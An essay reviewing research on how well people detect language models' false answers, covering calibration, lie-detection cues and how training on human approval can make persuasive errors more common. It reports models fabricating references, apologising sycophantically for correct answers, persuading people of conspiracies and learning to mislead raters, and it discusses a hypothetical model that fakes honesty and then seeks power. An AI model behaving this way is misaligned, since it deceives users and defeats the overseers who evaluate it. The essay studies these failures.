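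When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence had improved participants' judgement of the model, but it didn't make them more accurate when they overruled it. A reader who correctly suspects that answer B is wrong still has to choose between A, C and D, and most of these participants didn't know enough to choose correctly. A well-founded suspicion is more helpful in everyday use, because the reader can check the model's answer elsewhere or decide not to act on it.

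### Information missing from the prose

The difference between 0.59 and 0.75 means that the models' internal numbers contained information about their errors that readers could not get from the explanations. Part of the cause may be that the researchers gave the model its own answer and asked it to explain why it had given it, which invites a justification. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model would justify its answer even without that request, because it continues with text that fits what it has already written. They also suspect that training on human approval contributes, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

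The size of the gap depends on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models' internal confidence was low, so the models were wrong on 37 to 50% of them. The exam questions were hard for people without specialist knowledge, which makes the experiment a good test of what the text alone conveys. People would presumably do better on subjects they know. All three models are now old, and newer ones could change the result in either direction, since they may express doubt more appropriately or defend their mistakes more skilfully.

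A model doesn't always have a usable internal signal of its errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a small model from Meta on questions about scientists. The model could state the relevant facts when asked for them separately, but still got some of the main questions wrong. Six methods for detecting these errors, using the model's internal activity or signs of uncertainty in its output, had AUCs from 0.52 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The model was often confident when it was wrong. Better wording can't warn readers about such errors, because there is little internal uncertainty to express.

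### True and false answers to the same question

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the right and wrong answers were to different questions. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so a participant could have done better than chance by distrusting the answers to questions that looked hard, without learning anything from the explanations.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by preparing a true and a false answer to each question. They used 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a standard set with many questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether spicy food causes ulcers and what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the true answers, which the researchers checked by hand. The same models then wrote the false answers, using the true ones as a template so that the two versions would look alike. Each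 of the 599 participants saw only one version of any question.

The group that saw nine true and nine false answers rated the accuracy of the true ones at 3.98 out of 5 on average and the false ones at 3.06, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, even though the questions were the same. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) used the same design with older models, but included minor errors as well as major ones and also tested the effect of search results. According to Nahar and colleagues, readers in that earlier study also rated false answers as less accurate.

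But a rating of 3.06 is slightly above the middle of the scale. On average, readers trusted the false answers less but did not reject them. The average also doesn't show how many people believed a given falsehood, since everyone could have been undecided, or half could have been convinced and half not. Nahar and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI-generated character invented answers to unanswerable questions, and people accepted them more than half the time.

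Some of the difference between the ratings must come from what participants already knew. Many adults have heard that swallowed gum does not stay in the stomach for years, so they can doubt an answer that says it does without finding a flaw in the prose. The result is therefore compatible with the weaker one for exam questions, where participants had little knowledge to draw on.

People who dislike uncertainty were somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. Nahar and colleagues asked participants how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described them. The ratings of true and false answers differed by 0.72 among participants who scored high on this scale and by 0.93 among those who scored low.

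Some participants also saw the model refuse to answer two or four of the 18 questions. The refusals did not make them trust its other answers more. They were right not to, because in this experiment refusing some questions did not mean that the model had good grounds for answering the rest, and half of those answers were still false. However, participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, which they had rated as less accurate than the true ones. Training a model on such satisfaction ratings would reward it for guessing.

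### Answers that readers can check for themselves

How well people judge an answer also depends on whether they can test it without outside help. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked people, most of them not experts, to judge answers to five kinds of task. The answers came from models released between 2020 and 2023. Participants marked each answer as correct, incorrect or an evasion, or said they were unsure.

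The researchers looked for a level of difficulty at which people rarely accepted wrong answers, and found one only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anyone can check that "ngiotuq" spells "quoting" by matching the letters, but to check an answer about the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea, in Spain, the reader has to know the city already or look it up.

The models made more mistakes on tasks that people considered hard, though they also made some on very easy ones. Difficulty was therefore one of the few signs, if an imperfect one, that an answer might be wrong. Participants recognised which tasks were hard, but they did not reject more answers to them.

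Medical answers are particularly hard for a layperson to check. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. A model answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A doctor answered no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model's answer sounds cautious, and nothing in its wording shows that a doctor would disagree.

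In this study, four doctors rated a model's answers to 150 questions from real patients and judged 44% of them to be of low accuracy. Members of the public then read some of the answers without knowing who had written them. They found the inaccurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and said they would often follow the advice. They did rate the accurate answers higher, so they could partly tell the difference. The "low accuracy" category included even answers that three doctors had marked "maybe" and one had marked correct. Each answer also addressed a different question, so the comparison is looser than Nahar and colleagues'.

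*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a smaller study, recorded the brain signals of 27 people as each judged 120 items. The participants were right 84% of the time. They did best on errors about how things relate and worst on errors about what attributes they have, though the differences were small. People can therefore spot a model's errors under some conditions, and these participants must have had more to go on than people reading about unfamiliar exam subjects.

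In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people read a language model's explanations of an automated agent's behaviour. The paper reports no significant relation between the errors in the explanations and the errors people perceived, and concludes that people could not detect the errors. This conclusion is too strong. A real error raised the odds of perceiving one by an estimated factor of 1.6, but the margin of error runs from about 0.26 to 10, so people could have been very good at noticing errors, or less likely to perceive an error when there was one.

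| Study | Task | Model | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Exam and trivia questions | GPT-3.5, PaLM2, GPT-4o mini | 122 US adults | AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 |
| Nahar and colleagues | General questions, many about misconceptions | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 121 US adults (group without refusals) | Rated accuracy 3.98 for true answers, 3.06 for false ones, out of 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sums, anagrams, geography, science, text editing | GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families | Mostly non-experts | False acceptance low only for easy sums and many anagrams |
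| Shekar and colleagues | Patients' medical questions | A large language model | 96 members of the public | Inaccurate answers rated about as valid as doctors' answers |
| *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* | Spotting hallucinated content | AI-generated content | 27 participants | 84% accuracy |
| *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* | Explanations of an agent's behaviour | A large language model | Study participants | No significant link between real and perceived errors, with a wide margin of error |

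These results are on different scales, so they can't be combined into a single rate at which people catch a model's errors. Still, it is fairly clear that people do best when they already know something about the subject or can check the answer on the spot, and that the answer's prose gives them little further help.

### When errors become rare

False answers were common in most of these experiments. In Nahar and colleagues' study, half of the answers people judged were false. Steyvers and colleagues chose their trivia questions from a set of 5,000. GPT-4o mini was wrong on 37% of the questions they showed to participants, but on only 15% of the full set.

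People who use current models will often see fewer errors than that. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that five recent models scored almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions in that field. However, no single figure describes how often a 2026 model is wrong, because the rate depends on what people ask and how often the model declines to answer. Nahar and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that made the fewest errors in one test of factual questions when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

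Research on visual search suggests that readers may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. For example, people searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons miss a larger share of them when few bags contain one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs because searchers become more willing to conclude that nothing is there and stop looking sooner.

A calculation shows how large such an effect could be when someone judges a model's answers. Suppose a reader has an AUC of 0.60, like the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, and his suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for true and false answers. Suppose he also knows roughly how often the model is wrong and flags as many answers as there are errors.

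| Share of answers that are false | Share of false answers he catches | False answers he accepts, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 214 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 |
| 1% | 2% | 10 |

His ability to tell true from false is the same in every row. He catches fewer errors only because he has become less suspicious as the model has become more accurate. He also believes far fewer false answers, because the model gives fewer. He would be worse off only if his growing trust led him to use the model for decisions where a single error does much more harm.

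People learn not to use a model for a task it constantly gets wrong, but they don't learn this from occasional errors. Zhou and colleagues describe how this can happen with arithmetic. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models might still get 3913 + 92 wrong, but they could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people a reason to rely on them.

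The calculation assumes that readers keep paying attention, but they may not. *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* warns students and researchers against "lazy checking", because compelling prose can keep them from noticing mistakes. Even an alert reader may miss a false date because it looks the same as a true one, whereas someone searching luggage can see a weapon by looking in the right place.

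Readers also get little feedback about what they have missed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across a model's false statements, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One unsure participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Like the students' recollections of lies, the survey covers only errors that people noticed. More than half of those who had come across false statements said they had recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, so they may have missed better-written errors.

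The errors that remain in a very accurate model may also be harder to spot than the ones developers have eliminated. In the medical genetics test, the remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about conditional probabilities or on which the science was still changing, and models of different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. Few readers could correct those errors by reading carefully. But Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty and still made many errors on easy ones. Whether the latest models still make such easy errors matters because those are the ones an ordinary reader has a chance of catching.

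No published experiment seems to have tested readers on the errors that models released in 2026 make without being told to. Nahar and colleagues come closest, but they generated their answers in October 2025 and told the models to write the false ones. A realistic test would be expensive because it would need many readers. Steyvers and colleagues' participants each read 40 answers. If 2% of a model's answers were false, each reader of 40 would see an average of 0.8 false answers, so researchers would need about 1,250 readers to collect 1,000 judgements of false answers.

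## Which habits learned from human deceit carry over

Most readers can tell little from an answer's wording about whether it is true, but their experience with people might still help them. One reasonable argument is that language models learned to write from human text, some of it by people who were lying or bluffing, so their falsehoods should resemble human ones. Adults, who have dealt with liars and bluffers all their lives, should then recognise a model's falsehoods by the same signs.

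Several authors support parts of this argument without drawing its conclusion. Dearnaley (2023), in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, argues that models learn deceit from the many millions of human examples in their training text. When he asked an early version of ChatGPT to lie about where the Eiffel Tower is, it said the tower was in Antarctica. More sophisticated liars have to invent plausible claims, keep them consistent and keep them separate from their own beliefs. If a developer's training accidentally rewarded a model for deceiving people, Dearnaley expects the model would reuse the human methods it had already learned, because reinventing them would be much harder.

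He concludes that researchers should find the parts of a model that become active when it writes as a deceitful character, then watch those parts during later training. If they become more active while the model is supposed to be learning honesty, the developer should abandon that training run. He doesn't discuss whether a reader could notice the deceit in the text. His argument also concerns purposeful deceit, which most false answers to factual questions probably don't involve.

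*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) supports the other half of the argument, that people are equipped to deal with deceit. The paper argues that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, because depending on what others tell them would otherwise be too risky.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies ideas from personnel security to AI systems. It lists four things that make a person trustworthy: good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. It argues that the last three translate reasonably well to AI systems, while intentions are less clear-cut. But an organisation assesses an employee's competence and consistency over months or years, which is a different skill from spotting a false sentence.

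Long practice has mostly not made people good at catching liars, though the argument also assumes it has. People can tell whether a stranger is lying only slightly better than chance, and professionals who deal with liars do no better. Even if the signs of deceit were exactly the same in models, people would have little skill to carry over.

### Do models write like human liars?

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and a language model can disguise a lie. The researchers used short personal stories, some true and some false, and a program they had trained to tell the two apart. People and Meta's Llama 3.3 had to rewrite a story so that the program would change its classification, without changing what the story meant. They had up to ten attempts and saw how the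 program classified each one.

The model got 90.6% of the false stories past the program, compared with 52.7% for people. When asked to make a true story look false, people succeeded 52.2% of the time and the model only 4.2%. People adjusted their wording to suit the task, much as psychological theories of lying predict. To make a story seem true, they added sights and sounds and cut words about thinking, and they did the opposite to make it seem false. The model made changes that suggest truthfulness in both tasks.

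Even when the researchers asked the model only to paraphrase the stories and didn't mention lying, the program classified 35.4% of the rewritten false stories as true. Any rewriting would have caused some of these errors, because the researchers had chosen only stories that the program originally classified correctly and with high confidence.

So learning from human liars did not lead this model to write like one. If other models behave the same way, polishing a lie with a model will remove some of the signs that the liar left in it. However, the judge was a program, and nobody tested whether human readers would be fooled. The program accepted 91% of the false stories that the model had rewritten, but it could still distinguish them from true ones to some extent (AUC 0.77), so a stricter threshold would have caught more of them.

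### Judging what someone knows

People are better at judging what others know than at judging whether they are honest. In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to describe pictures on subjects such as basketball, classic rock and famous authors, and gave them 30 quiz questions on each subject. Another 160 people then read two writers' descriptions of the same pictures and guessed which writer had done better in the quiz. They were right 65% of the time after reading about one picture and 74% after reading about twelve.

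The judges did well. The researchers estimated that even someone who knew how the two writers had done on half of the questions could predict the winner on the other half only 79% of the time. Because the judges were choosing between two people, their scores are roughly comparable to an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with about 0.57 for detecting strangers' lies.

The judges relied heavily on specific details. One writer described a photograph as "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park", which contains two details, one true and one false (Michael Crichton wrote *Jurassic Park*). Counting details was sensible, because writers who got more than 90% of the quiz right gave over three times as many as those who got less than half right.

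Judges who knew less gave false details more credit. In the statistical model that Bower and colleagues fitted, each true detail multiplied the odds that a judge would choose its writer by about 1.38. A false detail multiplied them by about 1.15 if the judge knew half the quiz answers, and by about 1.00 if the judge knew 90% of them. The knowledgeable judges were right to give false details no credit, since these were almost no help in telling which writer knew more.

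This method worked because people who didn't know a subject mostly left the details out, and only 14% of the details they and the other writers gave were false. The researchers had told the writers to describe a picture in general terms if they knew nothing specific about it, so the writers had little reason to bluff. A human bluffer would have made the judges' task harder, and a language model would make it harder still, because it can supply names and dates on any subject, whether or not they are right.

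Checkable details are an especially good sign of honesty in people, because a liar has reason to avoid them. A scholar who invents a reference risks his career, since a colleague can easily look it up. Language models still invent references. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites a check of research proposals drafted by an advanced model without access to the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated.

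Bower and colleagues warn that simple signs such as fluency and amount of detail are likely to mislead people about machine text. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, an Association for Psychological Science column for psychology teachers, cites their experiment as evidence that non-experts may struggle to detect models' errors. That claim goes further than the experiment, because people wrote all of its descriptions.

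### Fluency, hesitation and confidence

People who speak fluently about a complicated subject have usually thought about it. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that this is why people take fluency as a sign of knowledge, and that the inference fails for language models, which write fluently about everything. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The model isn't faking its fluency, but readers can't infer knowledge from it as they could with a person.

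He says the same about warmth. Taking an interest in someone's problem requires time and attention, so it is some evidence that a person cares, but a model can be endlessly warm without giving up anything.

People have learned to discount other signals that are easy to produce, such as advertising slogans. They know that anybody can call a product the best and that the advertiser wants to sell it. According to Maynard, people fail to discount a model's answer in the same way because it looks as though it took effort, responds to the particular question, and comes with no obvious motive. He offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't report an experiment in which people gave a model's fluency more credit than a person's.

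*Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) extends Maynard's argument to apologies. Mishra showed the chatbot Claude a picture that resembled a well-known illusion in which two equal circles look unequal, but he had made one circle larger. Claude correctly said so. When Mishra asked whether this wasn't the illusion, Claude apologised and said that the circles were the same size. A person who backs down has usually reconsidered, but Mishra argues that the model only produced the kind of reply that tends to follow a challenge. This matters because people often learn of real lies from a confession, and a model can confess to a mistake it hasn't made.

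Jargon is another form of fluency. In *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks*, Bergstrom and West point out that each person belongs to only a few social groups, is expert in only a few fields, and can't talk like an insider anywhere else. A model can imitate any group that is well represented in its training text. Bergstrom could not pass as a radiologist at a radiology convention, but ChatGPT possibly could, and he and West think it could at least convince surgeons. Someone who spots impostors by their clumsy use of technical terms would not catch ChatGPT that way. Bergstrom and West add that the less a reader knows about a subject, the more credible a model seems.

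A person may hesitate because he is searching his memory or making something up, though pauses and other mannerisms are weak signs of lying even in people. Maynard holds that language models do nothing like groping for a word, and that voice assistants say "um" because their designers wanted them to sound natural. But models do compute an internal confidence that hesitation could signal, and readers in a study by Steyvers and colleagues were better at judging answers when expressions of doubt matched that confidence. Hesitation could therefore become informative if developers made a model's wording follow its internal confidence.

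People can learn something from a speaker's confidence because it has consequences for the speaker. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, a co-author of *Epistemic Vigilance*, argues that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch, who works on science education, agrees as far as human speakers are concerned, because a person who is often confidently wrong eventually damages his reputation. He cites an experiment in which people preferred a confident source until they found that it had made an error, and then preferred a source whose confidence matched its accuracy.

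Kubsch concludes that Mercier's reassurance does not apply to a model, because a model has no reputation at stake in a particular claim. This is the most direct argument against the carry-over claim. It implies only that people are using sound habits on a source the habits were not made for, not that they have become more gullible. A model's confidence still carries some information. The APS column reports that when people ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, high confidence usually goes with correct answers but the percentages are too high overall, as is also true of people.

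### Contradictions

The habit of looking for contradictions carries over intact to language models, because a contradiction shows an error whoever wrote it. If an answer gives two different dates for the same battle, at least one is wrong, and a reader can conclude this without knowing anything about the author's mind. The same holds when an answer contradicts something the reader knows to be true.

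Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. A correct answer is that some of the energy turns into heat and sound as the ball hits the floor. If the model answers that each bounce uses up some energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will notice the problem at once. But the model might say that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy. This is also wrong, because gravity returns all of that energy on the way down.

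A student who knows this may still not think of it, because the question doesn't bring the theorem to mind. Kubsch argues that he might sense that the answer doesn't quite fit and then let the terminology reassure him. He needs the habit of treating "I can't place this" as a reason to look further. Someone who has learned to be wary when a salesman's explanation goes over his head has practised something similar.

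A lack of contradictions proves much less. A liar has to keep his story straight, and many fail, so consistency is some evidence that a person is telling the truth. But a model can make the same mistake every time, for example because it is common in the text the model learned from.

### What one answer says about the next

People rely a good deal on a source's record. They trust a friend who has given them good directions before, and they may trust him on related matters too. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people decide whether to believe familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Part of the difficulty, according to Kubsch, is that a listener can ask who a human speaker is and who told him what he is repeating, but a model draws its answer from more sources than it could list.

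Kubsch argues that people imagine a speaker based on the tone of the text and their own ideas about experts. A reader who thinks of science as certain and technical may imagine an authority he has no standing to question. Another, whose community has had bad experiences with scientists, may imagine someone he should distrust. Both judge the text by the imagined speaker without evaluating its content.

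A model has a track record, however, and users see part of it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from that record. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

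For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to have an effect. People were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. They also seemed to take account of difficulty. A correct answer to an easy question about colours hardly affected their expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them.

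These are sensible ways to judge a person, since someone who fails at easy questions rarely succeeds at hard ones, but they can mislead people about a model. Llama-2, for example, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, then got an almost identical problem wrong. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident about the second.

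Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it nothing else, and all its answers will be right. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will assume that it can solve single-variable problems too. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

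The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. The researchers compared eight models' answers with people's expectations, as estimated by a small language model trained on the survey. GPT-4 fitted those expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, when users were assumed to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It fitted them worst, scoring 0.379, when users were assumed to want to be 99% sure, but the best score on this stricter test, from a much smaller model called Alpaca, was only 0.392.

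The stricter score counts wrong answers 99 times as heavily as right ones, so it mostly measures how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. Even perfectly reasonable users would put more trust in a model that is usually right, including on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's small disadvantage is therefore weak evidence that its pattern of errors is especially confusing. The models are also old, and the pattern may have changed.

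*Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), an MIT news article about this research, reports that participants were quite good at predicting how a person who had answered one question correctly would do on a related one, but much worse at predicting this for a language model. Rambachan explains in the article that models don't show the patterns of expertise that people do. This is close to a direct test of whether the habit of judging ability from a related answer carries over to models, and it seems not to. However, the article gives no figures, and the main text of the published paper doesn't report the comparison.

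The article also suggests a less pessimistic explanation, that people have had far less experience with models than with other people and may improve. Maynard makes a similar point about scepticism in general. People learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, so they could learn new habits for AI, provided its errors follow a pattern they can learn.

### Motives and the fear of being caught

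Knowing a speaker's motive helps only if it biases his claims in a predictable direction, as Landes's example of the would-be insomniac showed. When a model gives the wrong year for a battle, the year isn't predictably too early or too late, so the reader can't correct it by asking who benefits.

Looking for a motive to lie can mislead someone judging a language model. A person who knows the answer to a question and has no reason to lie will probably tell the truth. Even if a model has nothing to gain from lying, it may not have the right answer, so the lack of a motive is not a reason to trust it. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who find others biased or unreliable may turn to language models because these seem more competent or neutral. If so, bad experiences with human deceit could make people trust models more.

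Considering motives may become useful again when a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal. This is closer to lying than to bullshit, because the falsehoods push readers in a particular direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, report that models can persuade people of conspiracy theories. The goal might also be commercial. Maynard notes that the organisations behind a model may have interests even if the model has none. A customer can reasonably discount a camera shop chatbot's praise for the shop's cameras, just as he would a human assistant's.

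This only works if the reader knows the goal. Readers usually know that a shop wants to sell cameras, but they may have no way to tell that someone has instructed a model to promote a political view. Knowing the goal also doesn't help with errors unrelated to it. For example, the camera shop's chatbot could accidentally overstate or understate a camera's weight.

Dearnaley considers a more extreme case, in which a model has learned during training to pretend to be honest. He thinks it would drop the pretence in a situation that was absent from training and would tempt a person, such as a chance to seize power. If so, knowing human motives might help people predict when the model would become dangerous. It would help less in judging an individual answer, because the model would behave like an honest one until it dropped the pretence.

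Nervousness is a poor sign of lying, but fear of being caught does discourage people from making false claims that others can easily check. A listener may reason that a colleague wouldn't claim to have an Oxford degree if one phone call could disprove it. The same reasoning is unsafe with a model, because models sometimes invent references, as Kubsch mentions, which readers can look up. Developers can train a model to make fewer checkable errors, but it doesn't avoid them out of fear of embarrassment.

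### The cues compared

The table summarizes the evidence on each cue. Few experiments have tested individual cues in machine text, so in several rows the evidence is an argument about why the cue works in people.

| Cue | Why it can be informative about a person | Does this apply to a model? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | People may pause to search their memory or invent something | Only if the model's wording follows its internal confidence | Steyvers and colleagues found that readers did better when the two matched |
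| Fluency | It usually takes knowledge to speak well about a hard subject | No | An argument by Maynard, without an experiment |
| Confidence | People who are often confidently wrong lose their reputation | Weakly | APS reports that models' stated confidence is modestly informative but too high |
| Detail | People who don't know a subject tend to leave details out | No | Bower and colleagues found that detail revealed knowledge, but only studied human writers |
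| Visible motive | It shows which way a speaker is likely to distort the facts | Not for ordinary errors, but possibly for a model that serves someone's goal | Mostly argument |
| Inconsistency | Contradictory claims can't all be true | Yes, but a consistent answer can still be false | Follows from logic |
| Reputation | People who were right before tend to be right about related things | Partly | Vafa and colleagues give examples in which a right answer raised false expectations |
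| Fear of being caught | It discourages false claims that others can check | No | Kubsch cites a check in which 44.5% of a model's references were invented |

Checking whether a speaker's claims are consistent with each other and with what one already knows is the habit that carries over best. Levine gives roughly the same advice for human lies, which is to attend to the content and ignore the speaker's manner. Habits that depend on how much effort speaking takes, or on what the speaker has to lose, carry over worst. Experience with human deceit is therefore useful to people who learned from it to check content, but not to those who pride themselves on reading people.

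### What users say they rely on

Some users report relying on instinct. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Only 5% of those who had noticed a model's false statements, or about six people, mentioned intuition or common sense, while most pointed to poor content. One wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense", which is a comparison with what the person already knew.

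Intuition also influenced whether people checked an answer. Of the participants who used language models, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% did so in some cases and 11% never did. One person verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me", and another followed a "gut instinct" when an answer seemed strange. If people check only the answers that seem wrong, they will miss false answers that seem right, which a check would have exposed. Another participant had a better rule, and was more likely to check an answer if an error would have serious consequences, if the subject was outside their own knowledge, or if the answer seemed illogical.

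The survey paper recommends that users include intuition in their judgement, especially when they can't verify an answer. It suggests paying attention to coherent language, internal consistency and implausible claims. Looking for contradictions and implausible claims is good advice, but a model's language is coherent whether it is right or wrong. The survey didn't test participants on any answers, so it can't show whether intuition works. The paper acknowledges that quick judgements can also produce unwarranted confidence.

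About half of the participants said that encountering false statements had not changed their trust in language models, while 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some of those who reported a significant loss had not known about such errors until the survey showed them an example.

### The missing experiment

The obvious way to test whether skill at spotting human lies carries over to language models is to have the same people judge statements by human liars and then a model's answers, half of them false, on subjects they don't know well. If the skill carries over, the people who are best at the first task should also do well at the second. None of the studies of lies or machine text described so far gave the same people both tasks. Kubsch likewise says that people's tendency to stay vigilant remains untested, especially when a model is confidently wrong.

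Such a study would be difficult because most people are so similar at detecting lies that scores on a short test mainly reflect luck. The observed correlation between two tests is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If the lie test had a reliability of 0.2 and the test using a model's answers had one of 0.5, a perfect correlation between the two skills would appear as about 0.32. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as less than 0.1, which researchers could easily miss. They would need long tests or thousands of participants.

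Researchers could also have fraud investigators and customs officers, who have far more practice at detecting human deceit than most people, judge a model's answers, and compare them with other people who know equally little about the subjects. Because the professionals may simply be more suspicious, the researchers would have to compare how well each group told false answers from true ones, rather than how many false answers it caught.

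A training experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could randomly assign people to practise with feedback on human lies, on a model's falsehoods, or not at all, and then test everyone on new answers from a model. If practice on human lies helped, that would be the first direct evidence that the skill carries over. If only practice on the model's falsehoods helped, people could learn to recognise them, but their experience with human liars would not have taught them how.

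## Why training on human approval makes false answers harder to spot

Readers may struggle to find a model's errors partly because of how developers train it. A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor chatbot, so developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers. This training on human approval is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like other readers, the people who judge the answers, known as raters, overlook some errors, and the training can make those errors more common.

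### How the training works

Raters first compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices, so it can score new answers without a rater. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This last step repeats thousands of times.

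The truth of an answer affects its score only as far as raters recognise it. Training makes errors like the ones they catch rarer, but it reinforces errors that persuade them just as it reinforces correct answers, so similar errors become more common. This can happen even if nobody wants the model to mislead people.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of models' summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

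The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or authoritatively, and carefully checked some of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter.

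Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its rated quality, though good answers may simply seem more assertive. They also found that Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on a large number of human preferences, wrote more assertively than other models of the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and they didn't compare one model before and after such training.

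DeVilling argues in *The Polite Liar* (2025) that the training teaches models to guess instead of admitting ignorance. In one example, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm, although it had no access to a clock. DeVilling concludes that truth doesn't affect the reward, so the training produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. That goes too far, because Hosking and colleagues' raters did mark answers down for factual errors, though only slightly.

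### Which errors survive

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 400 of them are false. Half of the false answers are clumsy ones that contradict themselves or cite irrelevant evidence, and raters catch all of them. The other 200 are polished, and raters catch none. Training on approval removes the clumsy answers, but what replaces them depends on whether the model can find the correct answers.

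| | Before training | After, if correct answers replace the clumsy ones | After, if polished falsehoods replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| Clumsy false answers | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Polished false answers | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Answers that raters approve | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of false answers that raters catch | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Raters approve every answer in both cases, so the developer can't tell from their approval which has happened. In the first case, users still believe 200 false answers but get more true ones. In the second, they believe twice as many false answers. Either way, the remaining errors are the ones people can't spot, so a falling detection rate doesn't prove the model has become worse.

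### People judging a model before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

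For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

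Real people then judged the results. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each argument, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after its training on approval.

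| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
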